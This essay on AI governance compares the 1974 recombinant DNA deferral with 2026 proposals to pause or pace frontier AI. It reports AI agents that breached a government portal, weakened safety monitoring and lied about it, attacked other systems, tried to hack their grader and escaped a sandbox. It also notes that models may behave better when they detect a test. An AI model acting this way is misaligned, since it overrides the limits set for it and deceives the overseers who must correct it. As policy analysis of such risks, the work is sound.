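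Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one inserted gene in ten is hazardous, one experiment in ten lets bacteria escape, and one escape in a million leads to K-12 establishing itself. The chance of all three is one in 100 million. Even if every gene is hazardous and every experiment lets bacteria escape, the chance is still one in a million. Scientists therefore did not have to know what each piece of DNA would do, as long as they were confident that K-12 could hardly ever establish itself.

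NIH also paid for direct tests of the weakened strains. Researchers at Tufts University gave the strains to mice and human volunteers, a group in Texas checked whether the bacteria survived in sewage treatment plants, and a naval laboratory staged accidental spills. Spending on these tests peaked in 1978 at a little over half a million dollars. Meanwhile, other biologists discovered that the genes of plants and animals have a different structure from those of bacteria, so a bacterium is unlikely to make the right protein from such a gene by accident. This finding removed much of the worry about cloning random fragments of animal DNA.

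Participants at a workshop in Pasadena in April 1980 considered a more specific fear, that bacteria engineered to make insulin might settle in people's intestines and upset their hormones. They assumed the worst at every step: that the engineered bacteria replaced all the normal *E. coli* in the gut, devoted 30 per cent of their protein production to the precursor of insulin, and passed all of it into the blood, although the gut absorbs proteins very poorly. The result was 0.6 units of insulin a day. A healthy person makes 25 to 30 units a day, so even under these assumptions a person would get only about 2 per cent extra.

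Similar calculations for other hormones gave changes of less than 10 per cent. The result for interferon was less reassuring, because the same assumptions gave an amount about equal to the highest daily dose then given to cancer patients, and nobody knew what that would do over many years.

The Falmouth conclusions were also limited in scope. A bacterium that cannot start an epidemic might still injure a laboratory worker who swallows a lot of it, particularly if it makes a toxin. Nearly all the evidence concerned *E. coli*, and the Office thought that other organisms likely to become popular, such as yeast and the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, might need their own assessments. It still supported the ban on transferring genes for known toxins into bacteria.

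Curtiss, a microbiologist on the RAC who had joined the 1974 deferral, came to think work with K-12 was harmless and called for looser rules. By the autumn of 1977, Paul Berg largely agreed.

### A tumour virus in mice

Berg's plan to put a tumour virus's genes into *E. coli* had started the controversy, and its risks still needed to be tested. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, of NIH's institute for infectious diseases, designed a test with colleagues. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice and causes tumours in hamsters very efficiently. They reasoned that if *E. coli* carrying polyoma DNA did no harm, bacteria carrying DNA from other tumour viruses probably wouldn't either.

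Researchers first had to find out how infectious polyoma DNA was by itself. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at infecting mice. The typical infective dose was still only between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram. But animals that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

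The team then joined the viral DNA to a plasmid, put the plasmid into *E. coli*, and exposed animals to the bacteria. The bacteria caused no tumours. Some combinations of plasmid and viral DNA did cause infections when the researchers used them without the bacteria, so the experiment could detect a danger.

Most specialists accepted that tumour viruses were safe inside *E. coli*, but some objected that polyoma might be unusual. At one RAC meeting someone suggested repeating the work with several other viruses. The Office asked how many would be enough, and thought the answer depended on how each person felt about risk. It also described the experiment as a worst case because a few molecules of the viral DNA could cause tumours. That looks like an exaggeration, since the infective doses that Israel and colleagues measured in mice come to at least about 15 million molecules.

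Opponents of the research delayed the experiment by suing to block it in May 1977, and the court did not rule in NIH's favour until March 1978. The requirement to run the tests in a high-containment laboratory also delayed them. Fredrickson complained in the preface to his memoir that the strict rules had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks." A halt to AI development could also make the risks harder to determine if it stopped researchers from building the systems they needed to test.

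The results were published in 1979, after NIH had issued the revised Guidelines, so their publication can't explain the first big relaxation, although officials may well have heard about them earlier. In January 1978, while the lawsuit was still before the court, virologists had already recommended lower containment for most viral DNA.

### Interests and evidence

That recommendation came from a workshop in Ascot, England, and competition between countries strongly influenced it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the controversy, describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) pressed NIH to relax its rules. EMBO's advisers thought from the start that no one should need stricter rules than the American Guidelines. They planned their own polyoma experiment in 1976, partly to test whether the risks were real and partly to get the restrictions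 reduced.

In late 1977 EMBO's committee and the French authorities approved an experiment with DNA from adenovirus, another animal virus, in a P3 laboratory, while the American rules still required P4. John Tooze of EMBO then told NIH's December hearing that those rules were too strict, and the *New York Times* reported that European scientists were already doing experiments that Americans could not. Tooze, Rowe and Martin organised the Ascot workshop the following month. The virologists there concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in *E. coli* was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less dangerous. NIH adopted most of their recommendations in December 1978.

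The historian Susan Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that the controversy ended because governments, multinational companies, genetic engineering firms and scientists pushed to relax the rules in their own interests, although nobody had resolved the technical problems. Much scientific uncertainty remained, so the evidence alone could not have determined what the rules should be.

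The British case gives some support to the view that laboratory results were not all that shaped the rules, because who sat on the advisory committee also seems to have mattered. Wright's *Molecular Politics* compares British and American policy from 1972 to 1982. The British advisory group included trade union representatives for laboratory workers, and for a couple of years British policy differed from American policy. After 1978, worries about international competition overcame the unions' reservations, and the two countries' rules converged again.

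The change in the burden of proof is also hard to explain by evidence alone. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the December 1978 Guidelines suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. No number of experiments can show that recombinant DNA will never hurt anyone, so how much remaining doubt the public should accept is a political choice. The RAC also weighed benefits openly. It let researchers clone the genetic material of the foot-and-mouth virus because it thought the gain to millions of animals outweighed the possible hazard.

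The reply to Wright is that the evidence did change. In 1976 nobody knew whether polyoma DNA in *E. coli* would give animals tumours, and by 1979 researchers knew it had not. Specialists in infectious disease, epidemiology and public health shared the consensus, although they had less to gain from cheaper cloning than the gene splicers did. Walters points out that many other industrialised countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, but this could equally mean that they were all afraid of losing business.

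Wright's argument explains the timing of the changes better than their direction. Competition and scientists' impatience probably explain why NIH acted in 1978, before the polyoma results were published, and why it chose the advisers it did. But commercial interests alone do not easily explain why the committee refused to make the rules voluntary in 1982, when the industry was growing fast. Decades of safe experiments followed, and if interests alone had decided the matter, it would have taken great luck for the relaxed rules to be safe as well as convenient.

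We can't tell what would have happened if the test results had conflicted with the desire for looser rules. For AI, this is the more worrying part of Wright's argument, because companies and governments have similar reasons to want loose rules whatever the tests show. Several AI developers had already weakened their safety frameworks by early 2026, and none did so because its models had turned out to be harmless.

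### Restraint while the rules were easing

NIH relaxed the rules at a convenient time for companies. Eli Lilly was applying to use larger and larger tanks between 1979 and 1980, while NIH was lowering containment levels and cutting paperwork.

Companies could also see that the rules were being relaxed. The Falmouth meeting had taken place two years before Lilly's first application, and the December 1978 Guidelines allowed for their own eventual abolition. A manager deciding whether to wait four months for permission could reasonably expect the next application to be easier. Breaking the rules would have risked a scandal, and perhaps legislation, to escape a burden that was already disappearing.

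If the polyoma bacteria had given the animals tumours, NIH would probably have kept K-12 under strict containment for years and might have extended the bans. Genentech, which sold shares to the public in 1980, would have had to tell its new investors that large-scale production was uncertain. Companies might still have complied, since the danger would have frightened their own staff and neighbours. But they would have been giving up far more than they actually did, and we can't tell from the record how many would have kept their word.

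Lilly's regulatory burden shrank as its insulin got closer to market. AI safety frameworks instead call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable, so a developer's burden is supposed to grow as its product becomes more valuable. Under those conditions, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

### Which way the evidence on AI has moved

In March 2023 the known abilities of AI models were fairly reassuring. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's safety tests, said outside evaluators had found the model ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. GPT-4 could write code and answer questions about biology, but it was too unreliable to carry out a long plan on its own.

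Frontier models have improved quickly on tests of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests these models, built a simulated company network and hardened it, leaving no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without help in every run they completed, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. As recently as April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

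The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore do not show that either model could break into any company for $168. But these conditions do not explain the improvement over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded.

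The pace of development has also increased. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Well-specified tasks are the kind AI is best at, so the rest of a researcher's job may not be speeding up as much. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Rowe and Martin's team, by contrast, published its results in scientific journals, where anyone could criticise them.

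Incidents have also occurred outside laboratories. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. In June one agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister calling the incident "completely unacceptable," though he considered the direct effects minor. OpenAI later described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

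Nineteen cases do not establish a trend. OpenAI may have started looking harder or become more willing to publish, and many more people were using agents in 2026 than in 2023. The incidents still matter because AI agents have already left their test environments and broken into other people's systems. Critics of recombinant DNA worried that bacteria would similarly escape and do harm, but no such case is known.

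The best-known argument that people are overstating the danger is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They also distinguish what a model can do from the power people give it. A company will normally let an AI system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable at less important ones, so there should be time to notice problems. They think the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

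Part of this argument fits the evidence from 2026 well. The hacking tests measured ability in a network without defenders, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The recorded harm from rogue agents has been small. Someone who judges a technology by the damage it has done, as biologists increasingly judged theirs, could still call AI fairly safe.

The incidents are harder to reconcile with the claim that companies will hand over power carefully. OpenAI's agents got into a government portal because they had the ability and the controls failed, not because anyone had tested them and decided to trust them with access. Gradual adoption across the economy also offers little protection against a model that can do serious damage from inside the laboratory before any customer uses it.

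The biologists were confident not only because there had been no accidents, but also because they had found that at least one step on the way to disaster was extremely difficult. In AI, by contrast, tests have shown that models can now take steps that were once too difficult for them, such as breaking into a well-protected network. The hazard from AI has therefore probably risen since 2023, even though AI has not yet caused a catastrophe and we don't know how large the hazard is.

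### One bacterial strain and many models

A conclusion about E. coli K-12 remained useful because scientists kept using it. Laboratories had studied the strain for decades, and the version they used in 1981 was essentially the one the Falmouth experts had discussed in 1977. A recombinant experiment added less than 1 per cent to its genes. The danger to the public depended on the bacterium surviving and spreading, so evidence that it did neither applied to thousands of experiments with different pieces of DNA, including experiments nobody had thought of yet.

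AI has no equivalent of E. coli K-12. Companies train new frontier models to do things earlier ones could not, and some of those things may be dangerous. One model's failure to break into a network in a test is weak evidence that its successor will fail too. Anyone who had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in 2026 to predict what OpenAI's next major model could do would have been wrong within months.

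A model can become more dangerous after testing even if it hasn't changed, because users can give it better tools, let it work for longer or run many copies together. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, a problem that tests on bacteria never had.

Grace judged in 2015 that the risks of recombinant DNA were probably less novel than those of AI, which helps explain why biologists could settle so quickly how dangerous the research was. They could ask people who had spent their careers studying gut bacteria and epidemics, whereas nobody has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than today's.

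Some findings about one AI model do apply to others. If a powerful model cannot do something dangerous even with good tools and a determined tester, much weaker models probably can't either. That can justify lighter rules for smaller developers, but not for those building frontier models. Researchers can also forecast a new model's general ability from past trends, but they are worse at predicting when a particular skill will appear.

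The closest AI equivalent of the K-12 result would be a barrier that could contain any model. A computer with no outside connection might be one, since a model that cannot reach the internet cannot attack anything on it. But most of a model's commercial value comes from connecting it to people, data and other software. Biologists could do nearly everything they wanted with K-12 despite its weakness, whereas AI developers who isolated their models would have to give up much of what they are selling.

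## What carries over to a conditional AI pause

A conditional pause needs a trigger, a scope defining which work stops, an exit criterion, and a verifier who decides whether it has been met. The 1974 letter supplied a clear scope and a loose exit criterion, and left the rest to a conference. Between June and December 2026, AI companies proposed several ways of slowing down, and two delayed their own training. Each of these plans lacks at least one of the four parts.

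### The terms of the 1974 deferral

Paul Berg's committee asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give a bacterium a toxin or a resistance to antibiotics that its strain did not already have, including new combinations of resistance, unless the combination already existed in nature
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

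The second item reflected an old worry. SV40, the monkey virus in Berg's planned experiment, had already reached the public unnoticed. Fredrickson recounts that some lots of polio vaccine turned out to contain it, and that a 1961–62 survey found antibodies to it in many of the people vaccinated.

The letter did not restrict most other work. Scientists could go on studying the viruses and splicing harmless bacterial genes. For experiments joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the letter asked only that they weigh the plan carefully first, because the signatories thought a firmer demand would be harder to get accepted. The signatories admitted that they were guessing at the danger and that some worthwhile experiments might be postponed or abandoned. But a biologist who complied usually had plenty of other work.

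The signatories also said how to use the time. They asked NIH to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards, look for ways to stop the molecules spreading, and write guidelines. NIH established the committee on 7 October 1974, less than three months after the letter appeared, so a body was already in place to take over when the deferral ended.

Under the letter's terms, the pause could end once the hazards were better evaluated or containment was adequate. The letter didn't specify who would judge whether either condition was met, so the decision fell to the Asilomar conference, where about a third of the 150 participants came from abroad.

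Neither condition had strictly been met by February 1975. Results from the main test of a tumour virus in bacteria appeared only in 1979. The specially weakened bacteria needed for experiments under the strictest rules did not exist yet, and ten months after Asilomar, specialists were still expecting them soon. The participants ended the deferral because they had a plan for meeting the second condition.

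This was less reckless than it sounds, because under graded containment researchers could not start an experiment until its own safeguards were in place, and a few experiments remained prohibited. For American researchers who wanted to clone the hepatitis B virus, the deferral in effect continued for years.

### The calls to slow down

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause frontier AI development temporarily, or at least slow it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he doubted the call was genuine. He also said a slowdown was "literally impossible," partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's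 questions about how a pause or slowdown would work.

Employees of several companies signed their own statement in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should be developed. The first was that AI had been accelerating its own development since about the summer. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and other targets unrelated to their task, and had tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

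Other company heads responded within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right," that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Giansiracusa had been wrong about what Musk would say, although agreeing with an essay is much easier than delaying a model.

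The three-step plan began with outside evaluators inside each company and ended with coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training." Companies would take "adequate time" to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. He didn't say how anyone would know when the time was adequate, so the evaluators could observe a company's work closely but would have no agreed standard for judging it.

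He also said he had thought the 2023 call for a six-month pause made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Studying that year's models, he said, was like doing "experiments on bacteria" to understand human psychology. He argued that current models are capable enough to teach researchers something, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The biologists had an easier version of this problem because the bacteria they wanted to understand were already in their laboratories.

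### Two companies delay training

OpenAI was the first to stop, pausing training of its latest models a few hours after it disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. In one incident, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that this was the company's second halt in three months. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face.

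The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. By November it was saying, more specifically, that it had paused because an agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost."

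This was a rough conditional pause. Specified work stopped after something went wrong, and it could restart once safeguards improved. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was confident enough to restart, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had done so too soon.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said the company first wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.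 If it is not satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily did, for a short time, roughly what that promise had required.

The size of this sacrifice is hard to judge. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial," because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, uses a computer model of AI progress to estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model somewhat understates the effect. Both could be right, because Anthropic's next model may arrive six weeks late while the company's researchers keep improving their methods, and they can use those improvements when the run begins.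 The 1974 deferral, by contrast, stopped the risky experiments themselves.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that an announced pause actually delays anything. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a sham. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and evaluators with access to its training schedule could settle the question without a whistleblower.

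### Waiting periods and thresholds

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlined a possible law. Its most specific proposal would bar a company that trains a significantly more capable model from using it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version itself.

A waiting period slows progress less than its length suggests, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes research one and a half times as fast. In a 60-day wait, researchers do work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so they lose 20 days. After six such waits, they have lost 120 days.

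Forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model are about this size. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Lifland used it for two earlier milestones.

| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
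|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later (60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

These estimates come from versions of one group's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. They still suggest that the waiting period would provide months, but Amodei wants a year or two.

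OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people." Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Of the 2026 proposals, this one is the closest to graded containment.

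OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The measure is convenient if companies test their models on the same text, but it doesn't show whether a model can break into a network or hide what it is doing. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models, which is more useful but harder to quantify. As Constantin points out, the company did not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

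| Plan | Trigger | Scope | Exit criterion | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' deferral, 1974 | Alarm at a new technique | Two kinds of experiment | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate containment | None named; a conference in practice |
| Amodei's September plan | Missing | Pace of frontier development, without a halt | "Adequate time," undefined | Embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI's September pause | Its agents' misbehaviour | Training of its latest models | Its own confidence in new safeguards | OpenAI |
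| Anthropic's delayed run | Its view that its standards were too low | Pretraining of its next model | Enough progress on safety, in January at the earliest | Anthropic |
| Proposed waiting period | A significantly more capable model | Using it to improve later models | 60 to 90 days pass; no test | An agency that could extend the wait |
| OpenAI's November proposal | A threshold, not yet set | Going past the threshold | Enough safeguards, undefined | Missing |

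The waiting period is the most complete plan, but it ends after a fixed time, like the six-month pause in the 2023 letter. A company could wait 90 days, learn nothing about whether the model was safe, and then deploy it.

Another part of Amodei's proposed law would help with this by letting the government block a frontier model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this power but expects arguments over every use of it, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to settle the arguments.

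### Who gains from a slowdown

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt by established companies to shape the rules in their favour. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this as the obvious challenge to companies that say they want to go slower.

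It was a reasonable test, and the companies have partly passed it. OpenAI paused training less than two weeks later, and Anthropic put off its next training run. According to ABC News, Altman had already told people that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from the antitrust rules that restrict agreements between competitors.

Amodei's proposed law would also be an odd choice for a company seeking regulatory capture. It would let states pass stricter rules, and companies that obeyed it could still be sued for harm they caused through carelessness. A company trying to protect itself would normally want the federal law to override state laws and shield it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is often critical of Anthropic but strongly agrees with both provisions.

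Dave Karpf wants more regulation than Sacks does but is nearly as suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise any part that gets in its way. Banks put up with resident supervisors because the government requires it and can fine them. Evaluators Anthropic invites in have no such backing. If they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

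This is a strong argument against relying on invited evaluators alone, but a weaker one against the November proposal, which would legally require companies to admit evaluators. University biosafety committees had a similar weakness in the 1970s because each institution appointed its own, but NIH could at least withdraw funding.

A slowdown could also be profitable for AI companies. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an EconoTimes article first published by The Conversation, suggests that a slowdown might prevent harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' bill to ban superintelligence. Expensive standards and limits on chip exports might hold back smaller and Chinese rivals. The companies would also have time to earn back what they had spent, and a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving. These suggestions are plausible except for the one about an excuse, which now seems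 less convincing because METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

A precaution can work even when the motive for it is selfish. Eli Lilly followed NIH's rules partly because it wanted a drug regulator's approval, and the bacteria still stayed in the tank. The motive matters more when it starts to favour breaking the rule. Anthropic's 14-day wait may be an early example, because it is less than a quarter of the shortest period its chief executive recommended. The Straits Times links the difference to pressure from investors. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

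### China and the White House

If American companies slow down, Chinese ones could overtake them. Amodei accepts this, and wrote in September that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead" if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, so American companies could halt completely on their own for about that long before losing it.

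Amodei and Lifland reach different conclusions about a pause. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," and would combine a slower pace with export controls that hold China back. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

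Lifland's plan includes a response if talks with China fail, so it addresses the China problem more fully than it may appear to. But it depends on the American government wanting to negotiate and on each side being able to check what the other is doing. The biologists of 1974 also had no way to check what others were doing, as the secret Soviet weapons programme showed. The deferral held anyway because no one needed to match a rival's cloning experiments to stay safe.

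President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, telling reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that those asking for a slowdown wanted to stop the country's progress because it was far ahead of China. Condon reports that Trump had agreed that same week with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Amodei later welcomed a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents.

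The president's opposition does not prevent a company from delaying its own models. It matters more for an agreement among companies, because Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The 1974 signatories asked for a committee from an agency that was willing to set one up, whereas the companies in 2026 had no agency willing to support a pause.

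### A pause written on the 1974 pattern

To see how much of the biologists' design could be reused, suppose that the heads of the five leading American developers signed a short public letter with these terms:

1. **Trigger.** The pause begins when a model breaks out of a company's training or test environment and attacks someone else's system.
2. **Deferred work.** Companies stop using any model more capable than those already on sale to improve its successors. They also stop giving such a model's agents a route to the internet during training.
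3. **Work that needs care.** A company may start pretraining a larger model, but it first publishes its reasons for thinking this is safe.
4. **Work left alone.** Companies continue to sell existing models, train smaller ones and do safety research.
5. **Meeting.** Within seven months, developers meet with outside specialists, including some from China, to agree on graded safeguards.
6. **Exit.** Each kind of deferred work resumes when a company has the safeguards for its level and an outside body has confirmed it.

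Under these terms, the pause would have begun in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. As in 1974, the scope is narrow so that those asked to pause have less reason to refuse. A company could keep its customers and most of its research.

The meeting might agree on four levels, modelled on P1 to P4:

| Level | What the new model does | Safeguards before work resumes |
|---|---|---|
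| 1 | Nothing that models already on sale cannot do | Ordinary security and monitoring |
| 2 | Suggests improvements to its successor | A person approves each change; evaluators can read the records |
| 3 | Runs research projects for days by itself | No outside connection; evaluators can stop the work |
| 4 | Could build its successor without people understanding how | None yet known; the work stays off limits |

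Several of the steps taken for recombinant DNA have fairly close counterparts in AI. Companies can name the work they will defer, as the waiting-period proposal does. Isolated computers can serve as physical containment, at least for research, although agents have already escaped from environments that were supposed to hold them. Embedded evaluators could do the work of a local biosafety committee, and Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators.

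Assigning a level in advance is harder for AI. A biologist knew before an experiment whether the DNA came from a frog or a tumour virus, but a developer learns a model's particular skills only after training it. The levels above therefore apply to how a company uses a finished model. They would not stop a company from unexpectedly creating a level 4 model, which is why the letter asks for care before pretraining.

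The weakened bacterium was meant to do its job in the flask and die outside, providing a second barrier if physical containment failed. AI has no equivalent, because a stolen copy of a model works just as well on a thief's computers as on its developer's.

The biologists could also test their barrier against a numerical limit of one survivor in 100 million bacteria. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so researchers could expose them all to harsh conditions and check that roughly ten or fewer survived.

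An AI developer has to run its tests one at a time. To be 95 per cent confident that a safeguard fails less than once in *n* attempts, it needs about 3*n* attempts without a failure. A company could manage the roughly 3,000 clean runs needed to establish a failure rate below one in 1,000, but matching the biologists' standard would take 300 million. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that detects a test may behave differently, and more runs of the same test would not fix that.

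The letter also needs an outside body to confirm that companies have met the exit criteria. NIH's committee filled that role for biology and was already working when the deferral ended. No AI agency has that job yet. Until one does, the signatories could appoint a panel, but they would be choosing the people who judge them, and the panel could not stop a company that withdrew from the agreement.

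### If nobody can meet the exit criteria

The 1974 signatories accepted that some experiments might have to be abandoned, but the deferral ended too soon to show how their colleagues would react to a long halt. The people who decided whether to end it mostly wanted to get back to work, and they accepted safeguards that were still partly at the planning stage. This did no known harm because the hazard turned out to be small. An AI company under pressure to release a model could interpret its own exit criteria just as generously, with less reason to expect that the hazard will be small.

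Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe with high confidence, and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. If so, no American company would meet the level 4 criteria before its lead over China ran out. The signatories would then have to resume unsafe work, fall behind, or rely on an agreement already reached with China. If their letter did not say which of these they intended, the commitment would probably break down when it mattered most, because each company would suspect the others of preparing to resume.

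A fixed end date would avoid an endless halt, but work would restart even if no one had solved the problem. An exception for a rival that is catching up, like the one in Anthropic's old policy, gives a company that wants to use it a reason to exaggerate how close the rival is.

A better default would be for the pause to continue in fixed periods, perhaps six months each, with an outside body publishing its reasons each time it extended or ended the pause. If the companies could not meet the level 4 criteria, they could still earn money and study their models at the lower levels while the most dangerous work stayed paused, much as biologists cloned other genes while hepatitis B was off limits.

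This would reduce what developers lose during a long pause, but perhaps not enough to keep them complying. Hepatitis B was one virus among many possible projects, whereas AI that can build its own successor may be worth more to a developer than everything the developer could do at the lower levels. The first company to break the agreement could gain a large lead, so the top level would need the strongest enforcement.

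Anthropic will face a small version of the problem in January, when it decides whether to begin the delayed run. It chose its own standard and will also judge whether it has met that standard.
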